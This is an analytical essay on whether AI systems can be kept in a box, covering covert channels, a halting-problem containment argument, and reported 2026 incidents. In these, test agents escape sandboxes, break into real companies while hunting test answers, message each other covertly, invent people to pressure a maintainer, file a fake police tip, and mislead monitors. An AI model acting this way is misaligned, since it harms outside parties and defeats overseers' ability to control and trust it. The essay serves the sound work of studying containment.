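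Connected agents vary in how freely they can act. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as payments. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, completes tasks without asking for approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for it. Most products on the market fall between a sealed oracle and an unrestricted agent. Their developers use partial isolation to make the risks of access tolerable.

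Demand for agents is strong, though its size is uncertain. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62 per cent said they were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

### Models that developers have held back

Some models do run in real isolation. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. So some customers will pay for an isolated model. But the agencies wanted isolation to protect their secrets, and everyone else could still use GPT-4 over the internet, so isolating this copy did nothing about any danger from GPT-4 elsewhere. The agencies' analysts also read the model's answers and may act on them, which puts them in Alice's position.

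In the autumn of 2026 the two leading American developers both held models back, at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon afterwards, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

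Anthropic followed at the end of November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted better alignment and security around the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

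None of these measures isolates an AI. OpenAI delayed a product. Anthropic's pretraining delay applies to a model that doesn't exist yet. Its pause on general release limits who can use the new models, in order to prevent people from misusing them, not to contain the models themselves. Anthropic came closer to isolation in October, when it suspended live internet access, but only for its internal evaluations.

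The delays count against the view that no company ever gives up a commercial advantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost, let alone permanent isolation.

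Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practice. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy after a few recruits have done so. Isolation could in principle spread the same way. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too, and that it could set a good example just as well from second place. That objection has force, especially against isolation, which would delay a developer by far more than six weeks.

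An unreleased model is not necessarily isolated, because the developer's staff still run and test it, sometimes with access to other software. According to Gangwar, GPT-6.1 Astra accessed apps without permission before OpenAI had released it to anyone.

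## Does technical isolation hold?

Even if the guards are loyal and the developer is willing, the box itself has to work. This is the Walls premise. Computer scientists were studying it decades before the AI box became famous, and they found that even ordinary programs are hard to isolate.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a running program from passing information to anyone except the user who called it. Suppose a company runs its accounts through tax software that a stranger wrote. The company wants to be sure that the software isn't sending the figures to the stranger.

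A program can leak information even when the obvious routes out are blocked. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov distinguishes a program's declared outputs and the files it writes from its covert channels, which use mechanisms that nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program could compute heavily for one second to signal a 1 and sit idle for one second to signal a 0. Another program on the same computer could read the message from how slowly everything else ran. At one bit per second, this leaks 86,400 bits a day, enough to send a ten-kilobyte program.

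Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought that designers could close the other routes with little penalty, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. One remedy was to show each program a false clock that depended only on its own activity. Lipner wasn't sure this was possible, since users also have a sense of time outside the system. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in 1998, that a secure sandbox would be too slow.

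A covert channel needs a receiver, though. Lampson's program has an accomplice outside who knows what to look for, and a boxed AI may have none. Leaked information has no effect until a person or machine acts on it. The problem is more serious when several AIs share equipment, because they can be one another's accomplices. Bostrom's safeguard of releasing an answer only when several oracles agree would offer little protection if the oracles could settle on the answer beforehand.

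### A theorem and its limits

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strict containment is impossible in theory as well as in practice. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong.

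The theorem about containment turns a question about harm into a question about halting:

1. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program P, harmless in itself, and write a second program that first runs P and then, if P ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if P stops, and harms nobody if P runs for ever.
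4. The procedure's verdict on the second program therefore reveals whether P stops. Since no procedure can reveal that for every P, the supposed procedure cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They argue that containing it strictly would require simulating what it would do, and the theorem rules out a simulation that always gives an answer.

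The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, and a box doesn't need one. A cautious operator could run only programs that somebody has proved harmless. This would exclude many harmless programs, but the theorem allows it. By the same reasoning, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will erase a user's files, yet people protect their files by denying programs access to them.

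An air gap also requires no prediction of what the AI will do, because it blocks all transmissions, harmful or harmless. A timer that cuts the power after an hour stops every program, including those that would have run forever.

Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, someone could therefore decide whether any program on that machine halts. But 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could carry out the check.

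The theorem does count against one kind of containment plan, in which a sealed AI may write any software and an automatic filter releases all the harmless programs and stops all the harmful ones. No such filter can exist. A real one must reject some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through, which limits how useful a safe box can be. Whether the boxes developers actually build will hold is a separate question that needs evidence.

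### What happened in 2026

Between July and October 2026, two developers and a government institute disclosed that AI agents had acted on outside systems without authorization. Most of the cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which testers find out what a model can do by switching off safeguards and asking it to hack something.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI gave them no direct internet access, but they could install software through one internal service that was connected to the internet. They were also supposed to work separately. The models exploited previously unknown flaws to get onto the internet and began leaving one another messages the same way.

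The agents used their access to look for the test's answers. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Others gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the agents already had the right answer by then, so the break-in did not improve their scores, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

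Difficult tasks seem to have been part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A few agents read the board and refused to join in, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical". The board was an example of the confinement problem, since agents turned a service for installing software into a way of talking to each other.

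OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Its task was to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional network. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

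In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

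The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found its own case on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and in ten of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, about one in five of the 43 it took part in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

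AISI had intended to isolate the agents from its own systems but had deliberately given them access to the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. The maintainer was a little like a gatekeeper, except that nobody had warned them they were dealing with an AI.

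Anthropic disclosed more cases in October from tests and everyday internal use, some involving US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude bypassing restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form when it should not have. These models had permission to use the web but broke limits on what they could do there. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

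One of the October cases became public through the police. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that in July a model was interacting with randomly selected websites for a test when it reached one about unsolved murders and filed an invented tip. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

### Detection and response

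The claim that isolation reduces risk depends partly on someone noticing an escape in time to respond. In the cybersecurity tests, noticing took between three days and about seven months.

| Case | Unauthorized activity began | Testers detected it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI, second period online | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic, earliest case reported in July | April | 24 July | about 3 months |
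| Anthropic, case found later | January | August | about 7 months |

The table makes OpenAI look better than it should. Its agents had first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed within days, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon online again. Hugging Face then announced the intrusion before OpenAI had detected it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it ran on.

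AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alarm going off, so a quick response is possible. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring when its most capable models use tools in training or testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

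In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to use a sandbox with no internet access by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January.

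A model can apparently mislead automated monitors as well as human guards. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the malicious package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

### Escape or misconfiguration?

OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment, but Anthropic's went through a connection that people had left open, so Stanciuc is wrong to write that agents at both companies broke out. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* correctly reports that AISI's agents didn't break out either. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, attributes the accident to the testers, writing that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*,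 Schneier (2026) emphasizes the agents' role, calling what they did "genie behavior".

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

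Both readings can be true of the same incident, since a person can leave a connection open and a model can then misuse it, but they have different consequences for the containment objection. OpenAI's case is direct evidence against Walls, because models well short of superintelligence got through a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. A defender can reply that OpenAI had asked these models to hack and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. But the containment objection is meant to cover misaligned AI, and a misaligned superintelligence might try at least as hard without being asked.

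Misconfiguration is easier to fix. Anthropic found no recent case of a model breaking through its own sandbox software, but it did find misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited. Careful checks might have prevented all its incidents. This is only limited support for the strong claim, because containment depends on how sandboxes are actually configured, and Anthropic and Irregular both thought theirs were closed. Six runs in 141,006 is only about one in 23,500, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should still expect some failures.

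AISI's case is more relevant to Willingness than to Walls, since the barrier around its own systems held. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools and the test would be realistic. OpenAI's internal service similarly existed to let models install software. In each case the testers had accepted an opening to make the system more useful, as developers do when they give commercial models web access.

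### Why this does not settle the case of the air gap

None of these systems had an air gap. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a service that was connected to it. Without a cable or radio link to the outside, the models could have taken over every machine in the test and still had no network route to Hugging Face. The incidents are strong evidence about sandboxes on networked computers but weak evidence about computers with no network connection.

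Even Anthropic's stricter default is far from an air gap. It allows the sandbox one outside connection, to the model, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the sandbox encloses only the computer the model acts on. To air-gap the AI, a developer would have to isolate the servers that run it, much as Microsoft did with the intelligence agencies' copy of GPT-4.

An air gap would leave other routes open, including the people who carry data in and results out, and the physical effects in hardware that worried Yudkowsky in 1998. No incident in 2026 tested either route across an air gap. The closest evidence about the human route is the software maintainer who rejected the malicious code. AISI welcomed the refusal but was not reassured, noting that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.
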